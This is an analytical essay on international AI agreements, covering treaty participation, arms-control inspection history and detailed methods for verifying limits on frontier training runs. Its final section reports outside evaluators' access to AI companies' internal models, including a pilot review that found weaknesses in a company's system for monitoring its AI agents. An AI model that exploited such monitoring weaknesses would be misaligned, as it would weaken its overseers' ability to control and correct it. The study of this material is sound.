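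Payments may still bring more countries into a treaty. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, a statistical study of treaty ratifications, found that assistance provisions substantially raised participation, while monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect. Ratification is only a modest test of success, though. Barrett says the payments in the Montreal Protocol mostly shifted the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for poorer countries' cuts.

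*The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that paying a laggard in cash has another weakness in a technology race. If the leader pays in instalments, it can stop once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. If it pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. The paper proposes that the leader instead share some of its technology in return for the laggard giving up the most dangerous kind. The laggard then stays close enough to rejoin the race if the leader breaks its promise.

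The main precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states promise not to build nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and only nine have done so. Alliances with nuclear powers also explain some of that restraint, and critics think the civilian help has spread weapons technology. In the model, when being first is very valuable, this kind of bargain works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. If the laggard is too far behind, the leader does not need to offer it anything.

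### The American lead over China

The US-China talks partly fit this reasoning. Trump's refusal to open American work to a rival is roughly what the model predicts for a country that expects to win, while McGuire thinks China believes it can catch up. If the two governments see the gap this differently, their minimum demands may add up to more than an agreement can provide.

But Trump's refusal doesn't show that the gap is the obstacle, because he also compared warnings about AI to hoaxes. If he thinks a race carries almost no risk of disaster, he has nothing to gain by avoiding one and would refuse an equal limit even if there were no gap between the two countries.

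It's also unclear whether a larger American lead would make the race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technology, a laggard that is moderately hostile or not very capable holds off unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related result, that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, and falling behind seemed to push them towards unsafe development. Governments are very different from players in an experiment, but this is a reason to doubt that a laggard will simply give up.

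Chips are the obvious side payment, since Xi asked for looser export controls, but they are difficult to trade because China could use them to train the models that a limit was supposed to restrict. Safety techniques might be easier to share. Helping China test its models would reduce a danger to both countries and give away less of the United States' lead than chips would. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would be a small step in this direction, though probably too small to secure any restraint in return.

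### Consensus or voting

The number of parties also affects how they make decisions. If every country has to agree, each one has a veto. Barrett notes that consensus can bring in every country that matters and still fail to solve the underlying problem, because they all do too little. He calls such treaties "broad but shallow" and thinks they are sometimes the better choice, especially when wider participation lowers the total cost.

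Voting lets a majority write a more demanding text, but it can't make the minority sign. Helfer writes in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* that requiring each state's consent suits a world with no central authority, where compliance is already weak. But it also means that some of the countries affected by a problem will stay out of the treaty meant to solve it.

The Oslo Process on cluster munitions shows what voting can achieve. These weapons scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. Governments had tried to restrict them through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any state could block a decision. In 2007 a group of states gave up on that forum and started its own negotiations.

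*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, identifies four differences between the UN talks and the negotiations that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 111 states have joined. States had to commit to a shared goal before the negotiations began, and they set a two-year deadline. They also allowed voting, so no single state had a veto, and let civil society groups take part alongside governments.

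The United States, Russia, China and Ukraine have not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and Russia and Ukraine have both openly used the weapons in their war. Wan and colleagues argue that the convention has still damaged the reputations of countries that use them. That is plausible, but they don't measure the damage, and it clearly didn't stop either army.

We can't tell from one success which of the four features mattered. The states that wanted a ban chose to take part, so they might have reached agreement by consensus too. The shared goal probably contributed a lot by keeping out governments that would have resisted. Wan and colleagues recommend the same approach for autonomous weapons, where vetoes have also hindered the UN talks.

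### A broad treaty or a narrow one?

An Oslo-style treaty on frontier AI could probably attract many countries, but if the United States and China stayed out, it would miss most of the companies it needed to restrain. Suppose two countries produce 90% of the risk and a hundred others produce 10%. If an agreement halves the risk its members produce, one between the two countries would cut the total by 45%, while one among the hundred would cut it by 5%. The agreement between the two would be more valuable even if it were several times less likely to succeed.

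Egel and Vaynman suggest that many countries should commit to a general standard when a threat could come from almost anywhere and complying is easy. If the danger comes from a few rivals, they suggest that those rivals bargain directly. Adding a third party can prevent an agreement that two could have reached, which is why Egel and Vaynman are wary of three-way nuclear talks between the United States, Russia and China.

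By this test, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons should include many countries, since misuse could happen in any of them and most governments would give up little by joining. A limit on the most capable models should start with the United States and China. Two-party treaties also tend to have stronger inspections, as the next section explains.

A broad treaty without the main powers can still matter if its members control something that outsiders need. Egel and Vaynman point to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls against chemical and biological weapons and have made important progress without Russia. The EU has similar influence over AI companies because American developers want to sell there. Most countries that might join an Oslo-style AI treaty control much less that outsiders need.

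If only the United States and China agreed to limit their companies, developers elsewhere would have more time to catch up, and some American and Chinese companies might move their work abroad. The two governments could delay this by restricting chip exports to countries that refused the same limits. These restrictions would be easier to justify if other countries could join the agreement on reasonable terms, perhaps with access to some of the technology in return. Many of them would still suspect that the two countries were trying to stay ahead.

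## When do rivals accept inspection?

If the United States and China agreed to limit their most capable AI models, each would want to know whether the other was complying. Inspectors could check, but rivals have often refused to let them in. Inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also see things that would help their own side in a fight.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this transparency-security trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could save much of this by agreeing to limits that left neither side worse off. Such deals are rare, they reason, because opening military bases to inspection must itself be dangerous. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, isn't enough, because a state that means to comply can prove it by opening its bases.

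### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B might arm and state A might watch it. In each period, A either takes a costly action, such as attacking or building up its own weapons, or offers B a share of whatever they dispute. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it chooses whether to invest secretly in new weapons. A may notice the investment, and is more likely to if B has admitted inspectors. A version of the model in which both sides can arm gives similar results.

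B will keep a deal if it expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. Leaving out discounting, the condition is

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that one period's investment produces the weapon, and *τ* is the chance that A detects an investment that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is what the deal saves by avoiding conflict, *G* is how much better off B is when newly armed than when caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of investing.

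For example, suppose 100 points are at stake. A conflict would leave A with 60 points and B with 30, so avoiding it saves 10. If B armed first, it could get 70, a gain of 40. Each investment costs B 1 point and has a 10% chance of success. To meet the condition, A then needs at least a 22% chance of detecting an investment. If the chance of success were 20%, A would need about a 62% chance of detection, so weapons that a state can finish quickly need much closer monitoring.

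If A's spies and satellites are good enough to reach this rate, the two sides can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise a deal requires B to admit inspectors. B could later expel them and arm openly, which would be worth about 33 points to it in this example, so a deal can leave A with at most about 67. If the inspectors' discoveries would give A more than that in a conflict, A would rather attack than keep the deal, and B will refuse to let them in because it can foresee this.

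The table shows how quickly the room for a deal can disappear. It assumes that A detects nothing without inspectors, that B loses whatever A gains in a conflict, and that both sides discount the future by 1% per period.

| Points A gains in a conflict for every 10 percentage points of detection | Lowest detection rate that deters cheating | Highest detection rate that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
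|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | 25% | 70% | Yes |
| 2 | 28% | 35% | Yes, barely |
| 4 | 40% | 18% | No |

The top row illustrates that if inspections reveal nothing useful in a conflict, some deal will always work, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would see B start to arm and could respond just as well as if they had never made a deal, so A risks nothing by trying one.

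In the bottom row, no number of visits is both high enough and low enough, so the negotiators would have to change what inspectors learn on each visit. Under the cross-testing deal that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed, for example, neither company would keep the data it collected from the other's models.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq illustrates the trade-off. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. In captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, officials discussed whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. They had good reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also protected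 Saddam personally, so anyone who investigated it thoroughly would learn how to reach him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like this office and Saddam's palaces. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq resisted inspections only because of the trade-off, and could otherwise have accepted them, however intrusive. That goes a little too far, since they also report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which permanent inspectors would have hindered.

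Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could track them and the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on aircraft were harder to check because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would expose how low its military stocks had fallen, which the head of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

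British and French officials believed that intrusive inspections had worked in Germany after the First World War, which Coe and Vaynman take as evidence that they could have worked elsewhere. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) cites a less encouraging history of the same inspections. Many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods, and inspectors struggled to tell which machines served which purpose. One firm produced artillery while claiming to do railway work. So the great powers may have had no reliable way to check limits on armies and air forces, even if they had been willing to expose their secrets.

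The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that better design can weaken the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections. As a deal became more likely, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American sites, even cereal factories.

A Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 was a particular problem because the two looked alike from the outside. American engineers developed a scanner for the factory gate that measured a missile's second stage without opening its container. The measurement was enough to identify a banned missile but revealed very little about a permitted one. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet officials still complained later that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than allowed.

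Mikhail Gorbachev's government changed its mind about inspections at about the same time as the scanner provided a technical solution. It had decided that the Soviet military opposed inspections mainly to hide its own disorganisation. We therefore can't tell whether the scanner would have been enough under an earlier Soviet leader.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off didn't necessarily cause all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and they judged how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said about it. Officials who dislike a deal for other reasons can always claim that inspections would be dangerous. According to Gorbachev's colleagues, the Soviet military had done this for years.

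### Which technologies are easier to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They use two features:

- **Distinguishability** is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version into a weapon.
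- **Integration** is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors who look at a widely used technology are more likely to learn about other things too.

Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and letting them do so is more dangerous when the technology is used throughout a state's military and economy. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapon technologies, from machine guns to cyber weapons, and counted 29 episodes because some of the technologies changed over time.

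| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles since 1970. Rivals reached agreements, with and without inspections. | 16 episodes, including warships and tanks. Rivals reached many agreements, but relied on spying or tightly restricted the inspections. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 episodes, including nuclear technology. Rivals reached some agreements, by accepting intrusive inspections or by banning only a narrow activity. | 5 episodes, including cyber weapons and modern drones. Rivals reached almost no agreements. |

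The same nuclear plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants are usually isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so a government can admit inspectors without revealing much about its tanks or aircraft.

The categories are less clear-cut than they look in the table. Chemical and biological technology get the same ratings because both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to distinguish. Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless put chemicals in the bottom left and modern biotechnology in the bottom right, partly based on whether military or commercial concerns had mattered more in the negotiations. That may explain what happened well, but it would have been hard to use as a forecast.

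### How long-range missiles became possible to limit

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their missiles and bombers at current levels. It wanted to inspect missile production, and also space rockets, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for rockets and missiles. The Soviet Union refused. American officials also had private doubts, since inspections might reveal details of American warheads.

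Eight years later the two governments agreed, without inspections, to limit long-range missiles in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with making this possible. Satellites could count missile silos but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers instead.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets themselves had also become easier to tell apart. By about 1970, both countries were putting military missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch pads. The two explanations are compatible, and Jane Vaynman co-wrote both. But American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962, so the first satellites can't be the whole explanation. They showed where the launch sites were, but not whether a particular rocket was for space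 or for war.

Both explanations leave out the balance of power. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, but by the 1970s the two were roughly equal. So the Soviet Union might have refused a freeze in 1964 even if checking had been easy.

A technology can also become harder to limit. Early satellites had few uses, and experts could usually work out what each was for. By the 1980s, armies and businesses relied on satellites for many purposes, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. The superpowers tried and failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons.

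### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the main exception in the bottom-right group. It bans countries from developing or possessing biological weapons, but has no procedure for checking compliance. The negotiators left one out because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons, which it considered of little military use, and it assumed the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat. But the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme in violation of the treaty.

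Even this discovery didn't lead to inspections. The American government opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own research on defending against biological weapons, according to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite. Major powers blocked another attempt in 2001, as Wan and colleagues note. Biotechnology companies also fought inspections because they had valuable research to protect. Chemical companies had accepted inspections in the 1990s, but their industry was older and heavily regulated, and it had fewer secrets left.

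Rivals will sometimes sign an agreement they can't verify, particularly if they think nobody has much to gain by cheating. That assumption is risky for frontier AI, because a company or government that secretly continued development could gain a great deal.

### Is AI in the worst category?

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be hard to distinguish from civilian AI and to be built into many weapons and products, and they think this will doom attempts to limit its military uses. Inspectors might need access to a system's inner workings to tell whether it was military, and that could expose secrets about many other weapons and products. They suggest that governments restrict behaviour instead, because its effects are easier to observe. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war while leaving countries free to make them. But under this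 approach, other countries may discover a violation only after the damage is done.

This is a plausible forecast, but AI wasn't one of the 24 technologies, and the argument is mainly about distinguishing military AI from civilian AI. Inspectors wouldn't need to make that distinction if an agreement limited all models above some level of capability. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Such a ban would have been easier to check but very costly for the civilian economy. A limit on all frontier models has the same drawback, and inspectors might still learn secrets while checking compliance.

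Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Nearly all countries have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones and have no known major failures. But there have been few known attempts to cheat them, and a successful attempt might still be secret.

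Baker thinks verifying AI treaties could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties was, if researchers find ways to inspect AI chips without exposing the data on them. This would make AI more like nuclear technology, where inspectors can look closely at one thing without learning much about everything else.

### How common is strong verification?

Two analyses from Uppsala University compare larger numbers of arms control treaties. Both came from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, so they are best treated as preliminary.

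*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scores verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six variables, including how many ways there are to check compliance, how much access inspectors get and whether inspections happen automatically. The first two carry the most weight.

| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START I (US-Soviet long-range nuclear weapons) | 58.69 |
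| New START (its US-Russian successor) | 56.84 |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (surveillance flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

The method isn't precise enough to justify decimals in the scores, because Miars and colleagues chose the weights themselves, and their online tool lets users change them. But START I would probably score higher than the Biological Weapons Convention with any sensible weights.

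Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. Miars and colleagues also found that two-party treaties had stronger verification than larger ones, even for equally dangerous weapons. They suggest that Washington and Moscow could each demand rigorous checks from the other. However, the three highest-scoring agreements are all between these two governments and all cover nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them, so it's hard to tell how much the number of parties mattered.

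High-scoring agreements didn't always last, either. The United States withdrew from the Iran deal, the intermediate-range treaty ended in 2019, and New START expired in February 2026 without a successor.

Wan and colleagues sorted 128 treaties signed between 1817 and 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can check compliance. At the next two levels, countries either report on themselves or can only raise concerns with each other. Nearly 40% of the treaties had no oversight. Governments signed 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, but none in the 2000s.

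Parties to a treaty can watch each other closely even when its text doesn't provide for it, so the 40% doesn't necessarily mean that nobody was watching. The interwar naval treaties had no inspections because the parties trusted their spies, and the United States expected its intelligence services to detect violations of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty.

### Why oversight clauses might seem useless

Hoffman and colleagues found no benefit from oversight in treaties outside trade and finance, which is odd if monitoring matters this much. This is partly because their data left out two-party treaties, which include the most heavily inspected ones. There are also two ways oversight could matter and still seem useless in a comparison of signed treaties.

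Verification may decide whether rivals sign at all. If Coe and Vaynman are right, rivals do without inspections when spying is good enough and accept them when it isn't. Treaties with and without inspections could then have equally good records, even though the inspected ones would not have been signed without them. A comparison of signed treaties also leaves out deals that failed for lack of acceptable inspections, like the 1964 freeze.

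Hard cases may also attract more verification. Suppose that ten treaties on easy problems have no inspections and seven of them succeed. Another ten, on hard problems, have inspections, and seven of those succeed too, but only two would have succeeded without inspections. Inspections made the difference for five treaties, yet they appear to have no effect because both groups have the same success rate. The higher scores for dangerous weapons in Miars and colleagues' data fit this explanation, although a dangerous weapon isn't always hard to limit.

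The first explanation is fairly convincing for arms control, where negotiators have repeatedly failed to agree on inspections. It's less convincing for human rights treaties, which governments often sign without expecting anyone to monitor them closely. For those treaties, Hoffman and colleagues may be right that oversight does little.

Researchers could test these explanations against each other:

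- **If verification decides whether rivals sign**, better spying should lead to more agreements on whatever it makes visible. Records of failed talks should also show many that broke down over inspections when the parties had settled most other terms.
- **If hard cases attract more verification**, inspected treaties should do better than uninspected ones on equally hard problems. Someone who doesn't know how the treaties turned out would have to rate the difficulty.
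- **If oversight really does little**, neither pattern should appear.

Researchers could also learn from treaties whose inspections changed while their main rules stayed the same. Baker writes that governments strengthened the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's verification system after Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb despite inspections. Researchers could compare countries before and after they accepted the stronger inspections. Even this comparison would have a selection problem, because countries with nothing to hide may have accepted them first.

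## What could be checked in an agreement on AI?

An AI developer holds most of the evidence about whether it is following a safety rule. Outsiders can see its buildings and use its public models, but they don't have access to its training code or unreleased models. How much an inspector would need from the developer depends on what the agreement limits.

### What each kind of rule requires

| Rule | Evidence of compliance | Who holds it |
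|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | How many AI chips ran, for how long and on what | The developer and its cloud provider, though outsiders can see data centres and power lines |
| Safety tests before release | Test results, and proof that the company released the same model it tested | The developer and any outside tester |
| Protection of model weights from theft | Access records and everyday staff practices | Almost only the developer |
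| No use for a banned purpose | Training data, and records of what users asked and what the model answered | Whoever runs the model, which could be an army |

The size of a training run is the easiest of these to connect to something physical. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and that it leaves evidence before the model is finished.

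Testing is harder to check. Anyone can test a public model, but that misses models a company uses only internally. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), testers need the right model, both sides need to keep their secrets, and the tests have to measure the danger. Better technology could meet the first two requirements, but the third depends on a science of testing that is still young.

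Security and use are even harder to check. Employees could reveal whether their colleagues follow the obvious security rules, but probably not whether a skilled spy could get around them. Many military uses may need only a small model on a few chips, which is too little computing for most of the proposed methods to detect.

### Six layers of verification

The most detailed plan is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews. It covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips because electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up too little space to find.

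Operators would declare their large data centres and what they used them for. Inspectors would then have four questions to answer:

1. Did the operator really do the work it declared?
2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres do any other large jobs?
4. Does the operator have data centres it didn't declare?

A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a violation under each of the first three questions but a 30% chance under the fourth, a careful cheat would hide a data centre and face only a 30% chance of being caught.

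Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions.

| Layer | What it observes | What inspectors learn | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data on each chip | Signed records or a pass/fail result | Early versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Data that chips send each other | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
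| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Whether the chips did more work than declared | The sensors could be simple, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Reports of violations | Close to ready |
| Staff interviews | Employees' answers, and contradictions between them | Answers to agreed questions | Simple, with precedents |
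| National intelligence | Whatever spies can reach | Anything they find, with no agreed limit | Already in use |

The chip-based layer would use secure boot, which is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. That software could keep a signed record showing, for example, that a model came from a particular set of code and data. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run a program on encrypted data without either seeing the other's data. Both can read the program beforehand, and it outputs only the agreed result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

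Chips could also be designed to stop working unless they regularly receive approval. This would deal with hidden data centres, but it would give whoever grants approval dangerous power over another country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

Network taps and sensors are separate devices, so engineers can add many of them to existing chips. Both sides could inspect the designs and take apart randomly chosen devices to look for hidden spying equipment. Sensors are less precise, however, because inspectors have to infer what a chip is doing from measurements taken outside it.

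The other three layers rely on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. Under a formal programme, employees could read parts of their employer's declaration in private and meet inspectors in person. But a government could restrict forbidden work to a few closely watched people, and it will need fewer of them as AI does more of the research.

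Several layers of verification help if they fail for different reasons. Three independent layers that each have a 50% chance of catching a violation would together have an 88% chance. But a government that can frighten its engineers into silence may defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, so the combined chance could be much closer to 50%.

### How soon could inspections start?

Scher and Thiergart also give rough estimates of how ready different methods are.

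| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visit data centres, count chips and install cameras | Could start immediately |
| Slow the connections between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Attach a secure processor to each chip | Less than two years to design and test one version |
| Run confidential tests of a model | Basic versions soon, but perhaps not secure against a state |
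| Most other methods | Years of research |

They argue that more access can often make up for missing technology, so two determined governments could start with visits. That is true, but rivals have refused visits most often. Baker and colleagues would start with whistleblowers and interviews, and use searches for undeclared sites as a supplement. Both plans face the transparency-security trade-off from the start because they begin with people, who can remember whatever they see or hear.

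### Checking one data centre

An example with invented numbers shows how inspectors could check a limit on training without seeing the model. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a data centre has 20,000 AI chips. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, it does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ per day. A run at the limit would take

10²⁵ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 290,000 chip-days.

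Over 100 days, the data centre has 2 million chip-days available. The operator declares that it used them as follows.

| Declared use | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | 260,000 |
| Answering customers' requests | 1,600,000 |
| Secret government work | 140,000 |

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. The operator declares a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The declared run would therefore take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, or 260,000 chip-days, which is just within the limit.

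The inspectors then check the declaration:

1. **Count the chips.** Inspectors count them and install cameras so that nobody can secretly add or remove any.
2. **Set up a shared computer.** The operator copies its records to a small cluster that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and run the machines in an inner room. The operator controls the outer room, searches people as they leave and limits what data can come out.
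3. **Repeat some of the work.** The cluster re-runs random pieces of the declared training and customer work to see whether it gets roughly the same results. To pass off a forbidden run as customer work, the operator would have to falsify about 18% of those records. If a re-run always exposed a false piece, 20 random pieces would give a 98% chance of finding at least one.
4. **Measure the total.** Power meters show how hard the chips worked. If this measurement is accurate to within 5%, up to 100,000 chip-days could go unnoticed.
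5. **Add up what is left.** The inspectors can't re-run the secret government work, so at most 240,000 chip-days remain unexplained. A forbidden run needs 290,000, so there wasn't room for one.

The inspectors learn how many chips the data centre has and roughly how the operator uses them, but they don't leave with a copy of the model, its code or its training data.

The third step is the least certain. An operator might be able to invent records that pass a simple re-run, and researchers don't yet have a complete set of tests to catch this. The last step also leaves little margin, because two such data centres working together would have a combined 480,000 unexplained chip-days, enough for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

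They also describe a simpler way to deal with the customer work. Chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data during training, but much less when answering text requests. An operator could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The groups could still serve customers but could not train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would have to check the cables but wouldn't need to see any code. Losing the freedom to switch those chips to training could be expensive for the operator.

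### Would these methods ease the trade-off?

The shared computer is designed to ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because it takes in a lot of information but releases very little.

The general requirement, which Daley calls "filterability", is that the inspected side should be able to separate proof of compliance from its other secrets and then check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley considers it a conjecture that this is possible against a hostile state.

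Even harmless-looking results can reveal something when a rival collects enough of them. A series of reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs big experiments. Records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine these with satellite images and job advertisements, or store them until it had better AI to analyse them.

Daley worries that this could start a cycle in which one side shares less because it fears spying, the other becomes less certain and demands more access, and the first side's fear grows. Better monitoring technology could therefore make a deal harder to reach.

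This seems possible but not inevitable, depending on how many secrets a new method reveals for each violation it would catch. A power meter probably reveals fewer than a visitor walking around the building. Daley proposes joint trials to measure both what a method detects and what it leaks, which would be a good way to find out.

But trials can't settle how much certainty is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from a seismologist. Likewise, an engineer could calculate the 98% in the example but couldn't tell a president whether to accept it.

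Daley's own test case is less ambitious than a ban. The United States and China would declare training runs above a set size in advance and let a joint body monitor them. The runs could be as large as each country liked, so the two would not need to agree on a maximum size. A country that expected its lead to be permanent would still have little reason to give its rival advance notice of its runs.

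### Undeclared sites, better algorithms and untrusted chips

Even perfect inspections of declared data centres would not reveal undeclared ones, which can be hard to spot. Both plans therefore rely mainly on tracking chips, which few companies can make. Inspectors could track random samples of new chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, according to one estimate that Baker and colleagues cite, and someone would have to trace most of them.

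Better algorithms would weaken a limit even if everyone obeyed it. If a new method halved the computing needed for a given level of capability, a model that used to take the full 290,000 chip-days allowed would take only 145,000. A developer could then legally use all 290,000 to train a more capable one. Lowering the limit to 145,000 would make violations harder to detect, because a forbidden run could then fit within the 240,000 chip-days that inspectors couldn't explain. Some models can also become more capable without a new training run, by using more computing on each answer.

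Baker and colleagues accept that a limit of this kind can't last indefinitely. They think verification could give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. An agreement for that purpose could still be worthwhile, but its drafters should expect to revise the numbers often.

Trust in the hardware is a problem mainly for the chip-based layer. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's relevant security technologies in 2024. Engineers often can't repair a flaw in the chip itself, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China also has little reason to trust security features that an American company designed. Separate devices avoid some of these problems because the two sides could design them together and prioritize security.

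Inspectors also need to find a violation quickly. If the data centre in the example used all its chips for a forbidden run, the run would finish in about two weeks, and the developer could copy the model to other places before a check at the end of 100 days. So the inspectors would need continuous measurements and the right to ask questions at short notice, which are more intrusive than an occasional visit.

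All of this will take time to build. Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but nobody has tested most of those answers against a determined opponent. Precise measurements might also require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Scientists spent two decades developing the verification system for the later nuclear test ban. AI researchers could move faster, particularly with AI's help, but two governments that wanted an agreement next year would have to rely mostly on people to check compliance.

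### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have already begun to give outside evaluators access to their internal models. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable ones for a study of the risks from AI agents, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The access included the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which they reason before answering.

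Outside evaluators have since gained deeper access. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessors (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements.

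| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team or length** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| **May see** | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and employees OpenAI has approved | A handful of models, selected safety tests and their results |
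| **May publish** | Findings on risks, incidents and company practices | Two reports | Findings on released models only |
| **Company may redact** | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three evaluators may say publicly if redactions weakened or unfairly limited their reports. This improves on a pilot at OpenAI in July and August, when METR and the non-profit Redwood Research couldn't independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. With one researcher each and about three weeks, the two groups still found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. OpenAI said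 it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

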